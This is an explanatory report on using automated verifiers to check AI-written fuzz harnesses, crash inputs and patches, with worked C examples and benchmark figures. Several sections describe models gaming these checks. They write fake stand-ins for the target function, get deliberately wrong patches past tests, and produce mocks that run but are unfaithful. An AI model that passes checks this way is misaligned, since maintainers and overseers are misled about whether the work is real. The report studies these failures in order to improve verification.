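# Using automated verifiers to keep AI-generated security tooling honest

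## What can a machine check in AI-written security work?

A fuzzing tool tests a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, most of them nonsense, until one makes it misbehave. Security engineers rely on fuzzing because an attacker can often break into a program that mishandles strange input. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free service that fuzzes open-source projects, and says it had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities by late 2024.

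A fuzzer generates inputs and runs the program on them automatically, but for a long time people had to connect the fuzzer to each program, work out what each crash meant and write the repair. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of this work, mostly by writing harnesses, proof-of-concept inputs and patches. A harness, also called a fuzz driver or fuzz target, is a small program that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into calls to the code under test. A proof-of-concept input triggers a claimed flaw when the program runs on it. A patch is a change to the program meant to remove the flaw.

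A computer can partly check AI-written security work by running it. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a piece of work by running a fixed check, without human judgment. It can establish whether a harness compiles, whether an input crashes the target program, or whether a patch stops the crash.

Maintainers value evidence of this sort. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla's Firefox team said it trusted the submissions because they included minimal test cases, detailed proofs-of-concept and candidate patches. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI*, Mozilla wrote that the test cases let its security team "quickly verify and reproduce each issue". Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send its crashing inputs in bulk, without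 a person validating each one first. Some of the 112 reports Anthropic filed described real crashes that had no bearing on security.

### One fuzzing run, from bytes to report

Suppose a chat program receives messages in which the first byte gives the length of a name and the name itself follows. This invented C function copies the name into a buffer, a fixed block of memory, with room for eight characters:

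```c
int read_name(const uint8_t *msg, size_t size) {
    char name[8];
    if (size < 1) return -1;
    size_t n = msg[0];                       /* stated length */
    if (n == 0 || n > size - 1) return -1;   /* message too short */
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        name[i] = msg[1 + i];                /* copy the name */
    return name[0];
}
```

The function rejects a message shorter than the length given in its first byte, but it never compares `n` with 8. C doesn't add that check automatically, so a write to `name[8]`, the ninth element of an eight-element buffer, goes into whatever memory comes next.

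The harness for this function, in a file of its own, is very short:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *Data, size_t Size) {
    read_name(Data, Size);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer, a fuzzing engine from the LLVM compiler project, finds the harness function by its fixed name and calls it with each new input. According to LLVM's manual, *libFuzzer*, a harness must handle any input, including an empty or enormous one, never exit on its own, run fast, and behave the same way each time it gets the same bytes.

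The engine might begin with an empty input, which makes the function exit at the first `if`. A single byte with the value 5 makes it exit at the second `if`, because the five letters that should follow are missing. The bytes 2, `A`, `B` form a valid message and reach the loop. Each of these inputs runs code that no earlier one ran, which the engine detects using markers that the compiler inserted throughout the program. The engine saves each such input to a corpus and makes new inputs from the corpus by changing a byte, inserting one or splicing two inputs together. Coverage is the share or count of a program's lines or branches that ran during testing. These three inputs run every line of `read_name`, so its line coverage is 100 percent, but the bug has not yet appeared.

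It appears when some mutation produces a 9 followed by nine more bytes. On the ninth turn of the loop the function writes to `name[8]`. Even now the program may carry on as if nothing had happened, because one stray byte in neighboring memory often has no visible effect. For this reason engineers compile the program with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program when it detects an error such as an out-of-bounds memory access. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documents the most familiar one, which catches reads and writes outside a buffer as well as uses of memory that the program has already released, and typically makes the program run at half speed. One of LLVM's own tests for it contains almost the same bug as `read_name`, a write one byte past the end of a 42-byte array. Cut down to its main lines and adapted to `read_name`, the report looks like this:

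```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow on address ...
WRITE of size 1 at ... thread T0
    #0 ... in read_name ...
'name' <== Memory access at offset ... overflows this variable
```

The stack is the part of memory that holds a function's local variables. According to UNSW's *stack-buffer-overflow (or underflow)*, the main cause of this error is indexing past the end of a local array. AddressSanitizer ends the program at the first error it detects. libFuzzer then saves the ten bytes that triggered the error to a file as a proof-of-concept input. Anyone with the same build can run the harness on that file alone and see the same failure.

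A one-line patch, `if (n > sizeof name) return -1;`, placed before the loop, fixes the fault. An engineer checks it by running the saved file again and seeing that it no longer causes a crash, but a patch that made the function return −1 for every message would also pass. Differential testing can tell the two patches apart. It gives the same inputs to two programs that should behave alike and flags any difference. Here the programs are the old and patched functions, and the inputs are messages with names of eight letters or fewer.

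The sanitizer also makes errors. LLVM's developers do not expect false alarms from AddressSanitizer in general, though the newest documentation makes an exception for detecting overflows in containers such as C++ vectors. Misses are more common, so a clean run under a sanitizer is weaker evidence than a crash. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a variant of the tool and ran both versions on the Juliet Test Suite, a large collection of small programs with known flaws. Their variant missed 56 fewer cases than the original, so the original missed at least 56 known errors.

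### How Google handed the work to a model

Google automated the fuzzing workflow in stages, starting with writing the harness. In August 2023, Google wrote that OSS-Fuzz reached only about 30 percent of a project's code on average, and that the most promising remedy was more harnesses, but someone had to write them for each project. In its experiment, one tool found poorly covered code, and a framework prompted a model with that code and ran the harness the model wrote. If the harness failed to compile, the framework sent the errors back and asked for a revision. If it ran, the framework measured the change in coverage. At first the harnesses did not compile. After several rounds of work on the prompts, projects gained between 1.5 and 31 percent in coverage, and coverage of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files, rose from 38 to 69 percent of its lines. Google (2024) released the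 framework as open source in January, reporting coverage gains in 160 projects and two new vulnerabilities, in the libraries cJSON and libplist. By November 2024 the model was also running its harnesses, fixing their obvious mistakes and sorting the crashes, so it handled every step in Google's five-step account of a developer's workflow except fixing the vulnerabilities. By then the pipeline had raised coverage in 272 projects and found 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

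The pipeline automatically scored each harness on the four measurements listed in Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*: whether it compiles, whether it crashes when it runs, how much code it covers, and how many lines it covers that the human-written harnesses don't. These measurements are objective and take little effort to collect, but none of them measures whether the harness uses the library the way a real program would.

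### What a pass proves

A verifier can make two kinds of error: a false acceptance, where it passes work that does not do what was wanted, and a false rejection, where it rejects work that does. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of what models achieve when they can try a task many times, reported both errors from ordinary software tests in its own experiments. Often the check runs correctly, but people conclude more from a pass than the check established.

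| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | The code is valid given the definitions the compiler had | Whether those definitions are the project's own or ones the model made up; whether the code calls the right function at all |
| Runs without an immediate crash | Start-up and the first inputs do not break the harness | Whether the fuzzer's bytes ever reach the code under test |
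| Raises coverage | Some lines ran that had not run before | Whether they ran under realistic conditions, and whether a bug in them would have shown |
| Reproduces a crash | This input makes this build fail, and does so again on request | Whether the fault is in the program or in the harness (a false-positive crash); whether it matters for security; whether it is already known |
| Stops a crash | The saved input no longer triggers the error | Whether the cause is gone and the program still does its job; until someone settles that, the patch is only a plausible patch, one that passes the available checks |
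| Matches a reference | Two programs agreed on the inputs tried | All other inputs, and any mistake the two programs share |

A failure can be reproducible without being a useful finding. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs every day against V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. BigSleep is an LLM-based bug finder that writes a proof-of-concept test case for each bug it discovers, and Fuzzilli is a conventional fuzzer. Between April and September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports. The bug tracker classed 95 of them as vulnerabilities, and 45 of those were actionable, meaning that nobody had closed them as duplicates or intended behavior and a developer had committed a fix. Over the same months, Fuzzilli filed 316 reports, of which 178 were classed as vulnerabilities and 37 were actionable. Many of the remaining reports described real bugs that mattered little for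 security, and others repeated bugs already on file, so they should not be counted as false acceptances. The problem is not specific to AI, since 88 percent of Fuzzilli's reports were not actionable, compared with 90 percent of BigSleep's.

AI-generated security tooling is "honest" in this report's sense if it does what its passing result implies. A harness that raises coverage is honest if the new lines ran because it used the library properly. A patch that stops a crash is honest if the flaw is gone and the program still works. Honesty here is a property of the code, whatever the model intended. A model that misreads a header file and writes a well-formed but useless harness has produced something dishonest without meaning to. A verifier would treat a deliberate fake the same way, because it checks only the code.

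In its account of the Firefox work, Anthropic defines a "task verifier" as a trusted method of confirming that an agent's output "actually achieves its goal". For patches, Anthropic tried to approach this ideal with two checks. One tries to trigger the original bug again, and the other runs the project's test suite to catch anything the patch broke. Anthropic still did not guarantee that a patch passing both was fit to merge, and it advised maintainers to review such patches as strictly as those from any other outside contributor.

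The gap between passing a check and doing the job becomes more serious when the model that wrote the work is under pressure to pass. Developers now train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that an automatic check accepts. A wrongly accepted output gets the same reward as good work. This can lead to reward hacking, which is scoring well on the check without doing the task the check stands for. Reward hacking can happen without any plan to deceive, because training makes any shortcut that passes more likely.

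### The arithmetic of an imperfect check

How far to trust a pass depends on the check and also on what goes into it. Suppose a share *p* of all candidates is good. Good candidates pass at rate *s*, and bad ones pass at rate *f*, the rate of false acceptance. Good passes then make up *ps* of all candidates and bad passes make up (1 − *p*)*f*, so the share of passes that are good is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

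The share of accepted patches that are good depends on the quality of the patches submitted as well as on the check. If 300 of 1,000 patches are good, a check that passes 90 percent of good patches and 10 percent of bad ones will accept 270 good patches and 70 bad ones, so 79 percent of the patches it accepts are good. If only 50 of the 1,000 are good, the same check will accept 45 good patches and 95 bad ones, and the figure drops to 32 percent. Getting it back above 80 percent would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

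Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty on October 1, 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". When so few submissions are valid, even a decent filter passes mostly invalid ones.

The values of *s* and *f* are hard to estimate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers that developers use in training, and finds that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format, while tests that execute code, as nearly all the checks in the table above do, mostly err by accepting wrong programs. One study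 in the survey found that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, accepted 15.3 percent of the solutions that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those accepted solutions were wrong. Estimating *f* requires a better check, which also makes mistakes.

Retrying makes false acceptance more likely. If a bad candidate passes with probability *f*, it fails with probability 1 − *f*, and *k* independent bad candidates all fail with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

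1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If *f* is 10 percent, that probability is 41 percent after five tries, 65 percent after ten and 88 percent after twenty. A model that cannot do the task will therefore probably produce at least one output that passes the verifier within ten tries.

Real attempts are seldom independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, in which an automated attacker tried to get deliberately wrong patches past the tests. It succeeded on 18.4 percent of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5 percent with repeated attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 33 percent by the second. Evidently some test suites have gaps, while others rejected the wrong patches however often the attacker tried. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, since a model that receives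 the error messages after each failure, as in Google's compile loop, may become more likely to pass with every round.

If attempts are independent, retrying a single task until one passes doesn't change the share of passes that are good. Across a batch of easy and hard tasks, retrying lowers that share. For instance, the check from the example might be applied to 1,000 tasks, where the model gets 60 percent of its attempts right on 500 and can't solve the other 500. With one attempt per task, 79 percent of the passes are good, as before. With up to ten attempts per task, stopping at the first pass, nearly all the easy tasks pass, but so do about 326 of the impossible ones. The batch then has about 465 good passes and 360 bad ones, so only 56 percent are good.

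Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in practice. They had models of varying strength write at least 200 solutions to each exercise in HumanEval, another set of short programming problems, and used its standard tests as the verifier. They then ran the passing solutions against a held-out check, a far larger set of tests that the models could not see or run while writing their solutions. The more attempts a model had, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong, because it solved the easy problems within a few tries and only the hard ones remained. Weaker models also had more false passes than stronger ones, and some had so many that no number of retries would have let them match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

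Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of wrong solutions that pass against the benefit of right ones. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with computation treated as free. When the harm was high enough, the best number was zero. They name security work as a field where the harm may far exceed the benefit, since an undetected bug can become a vulnerability that someone exploits.

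## What does it prove that an AI-written harness compiles and runs?

Systems that use a model to write harnesses retry failed attempts automatically. As in Google's pipeline, the model writes a harness for a target function, the project function that should receive the fuzzer's bytes, and revises the harness until it compiles. The system then runs the harness to validate it and sends it back to the model if it fails. The loop stops when a harness passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

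Validation usually checks that the harness calls the target function, that it survives a short fuzzing run without crashing, and that coverage rises during that run. The run lasts 30 seconds in Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen framework. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) used one minute in *How Effective Are They?*, an early study of models writing harnesses. They reasoned that a well-tested library is unlikely to crash within a minute of crude fuzzing, so an early crash probably comes from a mistake in the harness. Coverage that stays flat for a minute is just as suspicious, because it suggests that the fuzzer's input isn't reaching the code it is meant to test.

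Besides these checks, Zhang and colleagues wrote a test for each of 86 functions from 30 C projects to confirm that the harness called it. For 29 of them, the test had to be more specific. Eight functions needed a test that the fuzzer's data went into the right argument, 16 needed a test that the harness also called other functions the target depends on, and five needed a test for outside conditions, such as a running server for a network client to talk to. A typical mistake involved functions that take a file name. The harness used the fuzzer's bytes as the name instead of writing them to a file and passing that file's name. Such a harness compiles, runs and calls the target, but it mostly tests what happens when a file doesn't exist.

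### Functions that the models made up

Two years later, *HarnessAgent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic failure using the same dataset, minus one project that would not build. That left 85 functions from 29 projects. The study gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-Mini, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3.2 three attempts each per function. A function counted as solved if any attempt produced a harness that called the target, ran for 60 seconds without a crash, raised coverage and passed the hand-written tests from the earlier study.

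Some of the harnesses that passed never used the project's function. The models often called functions that the project had removed or had never contained. Sending the compiler error back to the model did little good in these cases, because there was no real definition to look up. A model that couldn't find the right function sometimes wrote a placeholder with the same name in the harness file.

In the chat program from the previous section, this would mean a harness that defines its own `read_name`, perhaps one that just returns a fixed number. The real `read_name`, with its missing length check, would never run, so fuzzing could not find the bug. The harness would still compile, because the call matches a definition, and it would pass the call check, because the function has the right name. It would also be unlikely to crash, because its `read_name` does almost nothing. Coverage could even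 rise if the measurement includes code in the harness file.

With minimal context (no header files or usage examples in the prompt), 6 of Claude's 56 passes were fakes, as were 10 of GPT-5-Mini's 56, 13 of Qwen's 57 and 24 of DeepSeek's 61. DeepSeek produced no genuine harness for 48 functions, and the validator accepted a fake for half of them. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may fabricate less often, but the three checks have the same weakness whichever model writes the harness.

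### Rejecting a harness by name

A harness should call the target function and doesn't need to define it. Yang and colleagues therefore added a check that parses each harness with Tree-sitter and rejects any that defines a function with the target's name.

The table shows the results with and without this check. "Richer context" means the model also received the relevant header file and examples of other code using the function. The genuine passes in the fourth column are the passes minus the fakes.

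| Model and context | Passes, no name check | Fakes among them | Genuine passes, no name check | Genuine passes, with name check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, minimal | 56 | 6 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5-Mini, minimal | 56 | 10 | 46 | 49 |
| Qwen, minimal | 57 | 13 | 44 | 49 |
| DeepSeek, minimal | 61 | 24 | 37 | 42 |
| Claude, richer | 64 | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| GPT-5-Mini, richer | 70 | 5 | 65 | 67 |
| Qwen, richer | 64 | 3 | 61 | 61 |
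| DeepSeek, richer | 70 | 23 | 47 | 57 |

With minimal context, adding the check lowered GPT-5-Mini's apparent score from 56 to 49 but raised its number of genuine harnesses from 46 to 49. Yang and colleagues attribute the rise to retries. The check rejects fakes that the system would otherwise have accepted, so the model has to try again, and sometimes the next attempt is genuine. A difference of three functions could easily be chance, since the models' output varies from run to run. But the check didn't reduce the number of genuine harnesses in any of the eight comparisons, and it increased the number in five, by as many as ten for DeepSeek with richer context.

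The fakes also distorted the comparison between models. DeepSeek fabricated the most, yet without the name check it had the most passes of the four models with minimal context and tied for the most with richer context. With the check, it came last in both cases.

Better context raised the number of genuine harnesses for every model and cut the number of fakes by at least half for three of them. Usage examples made the biggest difference. Claude solved 50 functions with minimal context and 49 with the header file added, but 64 once it also saw how other code called the function. DeepSeek's fakes only fell from 24 to 23 with richer context, so the check is still needed even when models get better information.

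Yang and colleagues then built an improved system, also called HarnessAgent, and tested it on a larger set of 243 functions, one each from 65 C projects and 178 C++ projects. The system gave GPT-5-Mini tools for looking up definitions, header files and usage examples in the project's code. Within three attempts, it succeeded on 87.7 percent of the C functions and 81.5 percent of the C++ functions. When they switched off the name check, those rates fell by 12.3 and 18.0 percentage points, or 8 C functions and 32 C++ functions. For C++, only removing the header-file tool lowered the success rate more.

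If the final count still excludes fakes, removing the check lowers the success rate because an undetected fake uses up an attempt without counting as a success. The effect is much larger than the three functions that GPT-5-Mini gained in the first experiment. One likely reason is that a model with search tools can find the real function after a rejection, while a model with minimal context can only guess again.

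### What the name check misses

The check looks only for the target's name, so it can't catch other things a model might invent, such as a helper function that prepares the target's input. One of the compiler errors that Yang and colleagues reproduce concerns a function called `create_buffer_mock`, which the harness used without declaring it first. If the harness had declared it, neither the compiler nor the name check would have rejected the code over this function.

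A harness can also contain a genuine call that never runs, for example because an earlier step always fails. Yang and colleagues ran the harnesses from their improved system for an hour each and found that 12.5 percent never reached the target function, compared with 18.4 percent for the best older method. Another 5 to 10 percent of harnesses, across all the methods, crashed because of their own faults.

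Running the harness in a debugger can show whether it reaches the target. QuartetFuzz, the system Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, has the model write an input, sets a breakpoint on the target function, and checks whether execution reaches it. The model also writes inputs meant to expose mistakes in its own harness. When the researchers turned off both kinds of probe, 12 of 100 harnesses compiled and ran but never reached their targets. With the probes on, 96 of the 100 built and covered at least some code, compared with 64 for OSS-Fuzz-Gen using the same model.

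People make these mistakes too. Sheng and colleagues used their checks to audit 586 harnesses in use at OSS-Fuzz, which experienced developers had written and others had reviewed. They reported 53 violations, and maintainers had confirmed 45 of them. The harnesses for OpenCV's file storage and for the part of libyaml that writes YAML files were effectively dead code, though both had been compiling and running in production. Some of the existing harnesses that a model may learn from are therefore flawed.

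Reaching the target function still proves little. The harness that passes random bytes as a file name reaches its target every time. To catch this mistake, someone has to know what the argument means, and Zhang and colleagues had to write that knowledge into their tests by hand for each function.

### Cheating, or filling a gap?

Yang and colleagues describe the stand-ins as models exploiting the validation criteria, which they call "self-hacking". The stand-ins fit the definition of reward hacking, but that term often implies that pressure to score well produced the behavior, and nobody was training these four models on this validator. They saw error messages while working on a function, and their weights did not change. Earlier training on other automatic checks may have given them a general habit of doing whatever passes, but this experiment can't show that.

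A model that writes a placeholder for a function it can't find may be following a common programming habit rather than trying to deceive. To test a payment system without charging anyone, programmers replace the bank with a mock, an object that gives preset replies. Coding agents, which are models that edit and run code on their own, use mocks more often than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes made in 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36 percent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the rest. The name `create_buffer_mock` fits this explanation, since someone trying to pass off a fake would be unlikely to label it a mock.

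In a proper test, though, the mock replaces something the tested code depends on, whereas the fake harnesses replaced the function they were supposed to test. A competent programmer would know the difference, so even on the innocent reading the model made a serious error.

A test can pass even when its mocks are in the right place but behave wrongly. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong et al., 2026) tested models on 165 tasks that required supplying the missing mocks for tests of real Java and Python code. Coding agents, which could run and revise their work, produced tests that ran more often than those from models without such tools, but their mocks were no more faithful to the reference versions and no better at exposing faulty code. Giving the agents more time made somewhat more of the tests run, but it didn't make the mocks behave more like the reference versions. The agents got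 feedback from running code, much like the models in the harness loop, and that feedback improved what it measured, which was whether the tests ran.

Claude's fakes fell from six to none once it had the right information. That would be expected if it had been inventing only what it didn't know, but also if it had been trying to pass by any means, because the information made the honest route easier. Better evidence would be whether a model tells the user about the stand-in, and whether it still writes one when there is no check to pass. Gap-filling seems the simpler explanation for Claude, GPT-5-Mini and Qwen. It fits DeepSeek's 23 fakes with richer context less well, although DeepSeek may simply have made poor use of the information.

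The answer affects what a developer should expect after adding the name check. If the model was filling gaps, it needs better information, and the check mostly signals that something is missing. If the model has a strong tendency to do whatever passes, it may switch to another shortcut that the check doesn't cover.

### The same checks without a language model

In *No Harness, No Problem*, Sherman and Nagy use compilation, execution and coverage to filter harnesses built without a language model. They call the method oracle-guided harnessing, where an oracle is anything that decides whether a program behaved correctly. Their tool, OGHarn, reads a library's header files, which list its public functions and their argument types. It sorts the functions by role, such as setting up the library, taking in data or processing the result. It then builds a harness by trial and error, one call or argument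 at a time, and keeps a change only if the harness still passes all three checks.

OGHarn applies stricter checks than usual. It runs each candidate harness with sanitizers on a few sample files, some valid and some malformed, and discards the candidate if any file causes a crash or a valid file produces an error message. Valid files must also cover more of the library's code than malformed ones, because a library in normal use rejects bad input early. Coverage must also differ between valid files, which suggests that their contents matter.

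OGHarn produced 1,452 harnesses across 20 libraries. Sherman and Nagy fuzzed up to ten per library and found 41 bugs, all of which the developers confirmed, with no false-positive crashes. Hopper, an earlier tool that also builds harnesses by trial and error, found 10 real bugs and 54 false ones in the same libraries.

To get these results, OGHarn had to reject far more changes than it kept. For HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, it kept 76 changes and discarded 1,168,426. If the filter had let through one bad change in 10,000, about 117 would have survived, more than the total it kept. The check that rejected the most changes varied by library. Compilation accounted for 98 percent of the discards for the text-matching library PCRE2, while coverage accounted for 92 percent for the compression library zlib.

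OGHarn can't fake the target function, because it only arranges calls to functions that the headers declare. The only functions it writes itself are trivial error handlers, which library users are expected to supply. Compiling and running is therefore stronger evidence for a harness from OGHarn than for one from a language model, which can write any code. This restriction isn't enough by itself, though. Hopper also calls a library's real functions, but often in the wrong order or with impossible arguments. OGHarn's stricter filtering is the most likely reason it avoided those errors.

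The restriction also limits what OGHarn can test. It can't reach internal functions that the headers leave out, which were a main concern of Yang and colleagues, and it doesn't support most libraries that need a server and a client. Its median coverage was 14 percent higher than that of human-written harnesses but 31 percent lower than Hopper's.

Sherman and Nagy looked for misuse by fuzzing all 1,452 harnesses for an hour at a time and inspecting the 38 that crashed often or stopped gaining coverage. They judged all 38 to be valid uses of their libraries, though this search would have missed misuse that caused neither symptom. But the valid harnesses were not necessarily useful. Thirty-six of the 38 had stopped gaining coverage, many because the function they called hardly depends on its input. One opened an SQLite database and immediately called the function that writes pending changes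 to disk, before anything had changed.

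## What does a reproducible crash prove?

A harness that calls the right function can still crash for the wrong reason. Rerunning a crashing input saved by a fuzzer establishes only that the program crashed. An engineer needs other evidence to conclude that the fault is in the program rather than the harness, that real input could cause the same crash, or that the crash matters for security.

For a crash in the chat program's `read_name` function, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a harness passes the function the fuzzer's bytes but always reports their length as 100 bytes. If the fuzzer supplies only three bytes and the first is a 5, `read_name` relies on the reported length and reads past the end of the data, and AddressSanitizer stops the program. The mistake is in the harness, even though the same input will cause the same crash every time and the error report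 will point to a line in `read_name`.

A correct harness would find the real bug, the missing comparison with 8. Even that bug might be harmless in the actual chat program. If the code that receives messages throws away any message longer than nine bytes before calling `read_name`, the name can never have more than eight letters and the buffer can't overflow. If long messages do get through, how much the bug matters depends on who can send them. It is serious if a stranger on the internet can overwrite memory in someone else's chat program, but not if users can only crash their own copies.

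### Functions cut off from their usual callers

Crashes that happen only under a harness are common in OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's harness-writing system, because it picks functions that existing harnesses rarely reach. These functions usually lie deep inside a program, and its harnesses call them directly, skipping the code that would normally prepare and check their arguments. A fuzzer that goes through the program's public entry points runs that code, so the crashes it finds are usually real bugs, but it has trouble getting deep into the program.

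In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Purdue University and Google measured false-positive crashes and tried to reduce them. They ran OSS-Fuzz-Gen with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,555 functions from 336 projects. The system made ten attempts at a harness for each function, revised each attempt up to five times, and fuzzed each harness for five minutes. This baseline run produced 5,080 crashes, more than three per function. The pipeline itself labelled 3,583 of them, about 70 percent, as false positives. AI agents assigned most of these labels, so the percentage is only an estimate.

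One example comes from LibRaw, a library that reads raw image files from digital cameras. Its function `crxDecodePlane` expects a pointer to a complete image object and uses the object without checking it. The generated harness instead gave the function up to 2,048 random bytes. The function treated those bytes as an image object, tried to read memory that didn't belong to it, and crashed. In normal use, other LibRaw functions build the object first, so this crash can't happen outside the harness unless one of them builds it wrongly.

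Another example comes from a real oversight in the code. FlexBuffers is a format for storing structured data, and its `GetRoot` function reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. When the fuzzer supplied a single byte, the function read out of bounds. However, `flatc`, a command-line tool that reads FlexBuffers files, first rejects any buffer shorter than three bytes, so no file given to `flatc` can cause the crash. A different program that called `GetRoot` without that check could still crash. Whether the crash is a false positive therefore depends on which callers are considered, and a library's maintainers can't see all of its callers.

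The team first tried to prevent false crashes by adding an agent that reads the target function and its callers and writes constraints for the harness, such as which LibRaw function must set up the image object. The share of harnesses that met all their constraints, as judged by Gemini, rose from 39 to 63 percent, but crashes fell by only about 5 percent, to 4,835. The team examined 20 crashes that the constraints had failed to prevent, and 16 had happened outside the function the agent analyzed. In one case, an agent responsible for raising coverage had suggested a change that broke a constraint.

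### Asking a model whether a crash is real

One input that enters through a public entry point and causes a crash proves that the crash is reachable. Running the program can't prove that a crash is unreachable, because even after a thousand inputs fail to cause it, the next one might. Program-analysis tools can sometimes show that no input will cause the crash, but Amusuo and colleagues considered them too complex to use across so many different projects.

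They used a model instead. One agent uses a debugger to decide whether the harness or the program caused each crash. If it attributes the crash to the program, a validation agent searches the source code for the function's callers and judges whether their checks would have prevented the crash. The validation agent isn't a verifier in this report's sense, because it relies on a model's judgment rather than a fixed check.

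The validation agent discarded 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes that the first agent had blamed on the program. The share ranged from 57 to 65 percent, depending on the batch. Maintainers would have far fewer reports to read, provided that the agent discarded the right ones.

There is little evidence on that. When the team reviewed 20 of the agent's analyses by hand, they found only 10 reliable, meaning that the agent had followed its instructions and supported its claims with source code. In five of the others, the agent had misidentified where the crash happened, often because the first agent's account was imprecise. With a sample of 20, the true share of reliable analyses could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. An unreliable analysis can reach the right conclusion by luck, so the agent's verdicts may be right more than half the time. The study did not measure how many of the discarded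 crashes were real bugs.

The verdicts were also unstable. The team ran the agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same verdict all three times for 137 of them, or 68 percent. They took this as a sign of accuracy, citing earlier work that found language models' consistent answers more likely to be correct. But 130 of the stable verdicts were "false positive" and only six were "real". Consistency alone doesn't show that the agent was accurate, because an agent that dismissed every crash would also be consistent and would miss every real bug.

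The team examined ten of the cases where the verdict changed. Five resulted from different assumptions about how people use the software. In one of these, the crash required a setting to be zero. It was judged feasible in one run because users control that setting, but not in another, on the assumption that no user would choose zero. Four more cases were disagreements about whether the crashing function was reachable. In one of these, three public functions led to the crash, but the project itself always called them correctly, much the same problem as with `GetRoot`. Such a case can't be settled from the source code until someone decides how much misuse a library should tolerate.

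Amusuo and colleagues suggest the stronger method of building the whole program and generating an input to its public entry point that triggers the crash. A machine could then confirm reachable crashes again, but crashes for which no one finds an input would remain unresolved.

### Grading a crash against the fixed program

A benchmark can avoid most of these judgments by using vulnerabilities that maintainers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects, all found by OSS-Fuzz. The AI agent gets a project's source code from just before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must write a proof-of-concept input. It can run its attempts on the unfixed program, read the output and try again.

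An input counts as a success only if it causes a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch and none in the version after it. If the benchmark required only the crash before the patch, an agent could pass by triggering an unrelated bug. The two versions differ only by the patch, so a crash that disappears almost certainly depends on something the patch changed. For `read_name`, the ten-byte message that starts with a 9 would pass, because the original function crashes on it and the patched one rejects it.

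This test can reject a correct input if the patch was incomplete, because the input may trigger the exact flaw described and still crash the patched version. Wang and colleagues investigated inputs that still caused crashes after the patch and traced them to at least 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The benchmark counts such inputs as failures, although a maintainer might value them more than another reproduction of an old bug.

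CyberGym covers only memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, mostly in C and C++ programs. Many flaws never cause a crash. For example, a compression library may silently return the wrong data. Ordinary fuzzing has the same limitation. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) inspected 1,068 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and found that 63.9 percent relied on crashes alone to reveal bugs. Fewer than a fifth checked whether the library had produced a correct result.

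Scores on CyberGym have risen quickly. In the original paper, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest without extended reasoning, at 17.9 percent, while GPT-5 rose from 7.7 to 22.0 percent when it could reason at length before acting. Tech Jack Solutions, which compiles published scores, lists 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 65 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83.1 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026. It warns that the paper's scores come from a subset of 300 tasks and Anthropic's from all 1,507, with one attempt per task. At a score of 22 percent, the sampling error on 300 tasks is only about five percentage points, so the choice of subset is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

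More recent discussion is about scores above 90 percent. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that a difference between 90 and 95 percent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security work. The company wants tests that measure whether a model can judge reachability and how many false positives the model produces for each confirmed issue. According to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the group behind CyberGym had a successor benchmark by June 2026, CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether agents can handle a vulnerability through its full lifecycle.

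The demand for new tests makes sense because every CyberGym task contains a flaw that maintainers have already accepted. A model with a perfect score could still report hundreds of nonexistent or trivial flaws in a program that has none worth fixing. Wang and colleagues also tried a harder setting, in which agents searched 431 projects without any description of a flaw. The agents found 25 new vulnerabilities. GPT-5's 56 crashes in that search yielded 22 confirmed vulnerabilities.

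### What curl's maintainers received

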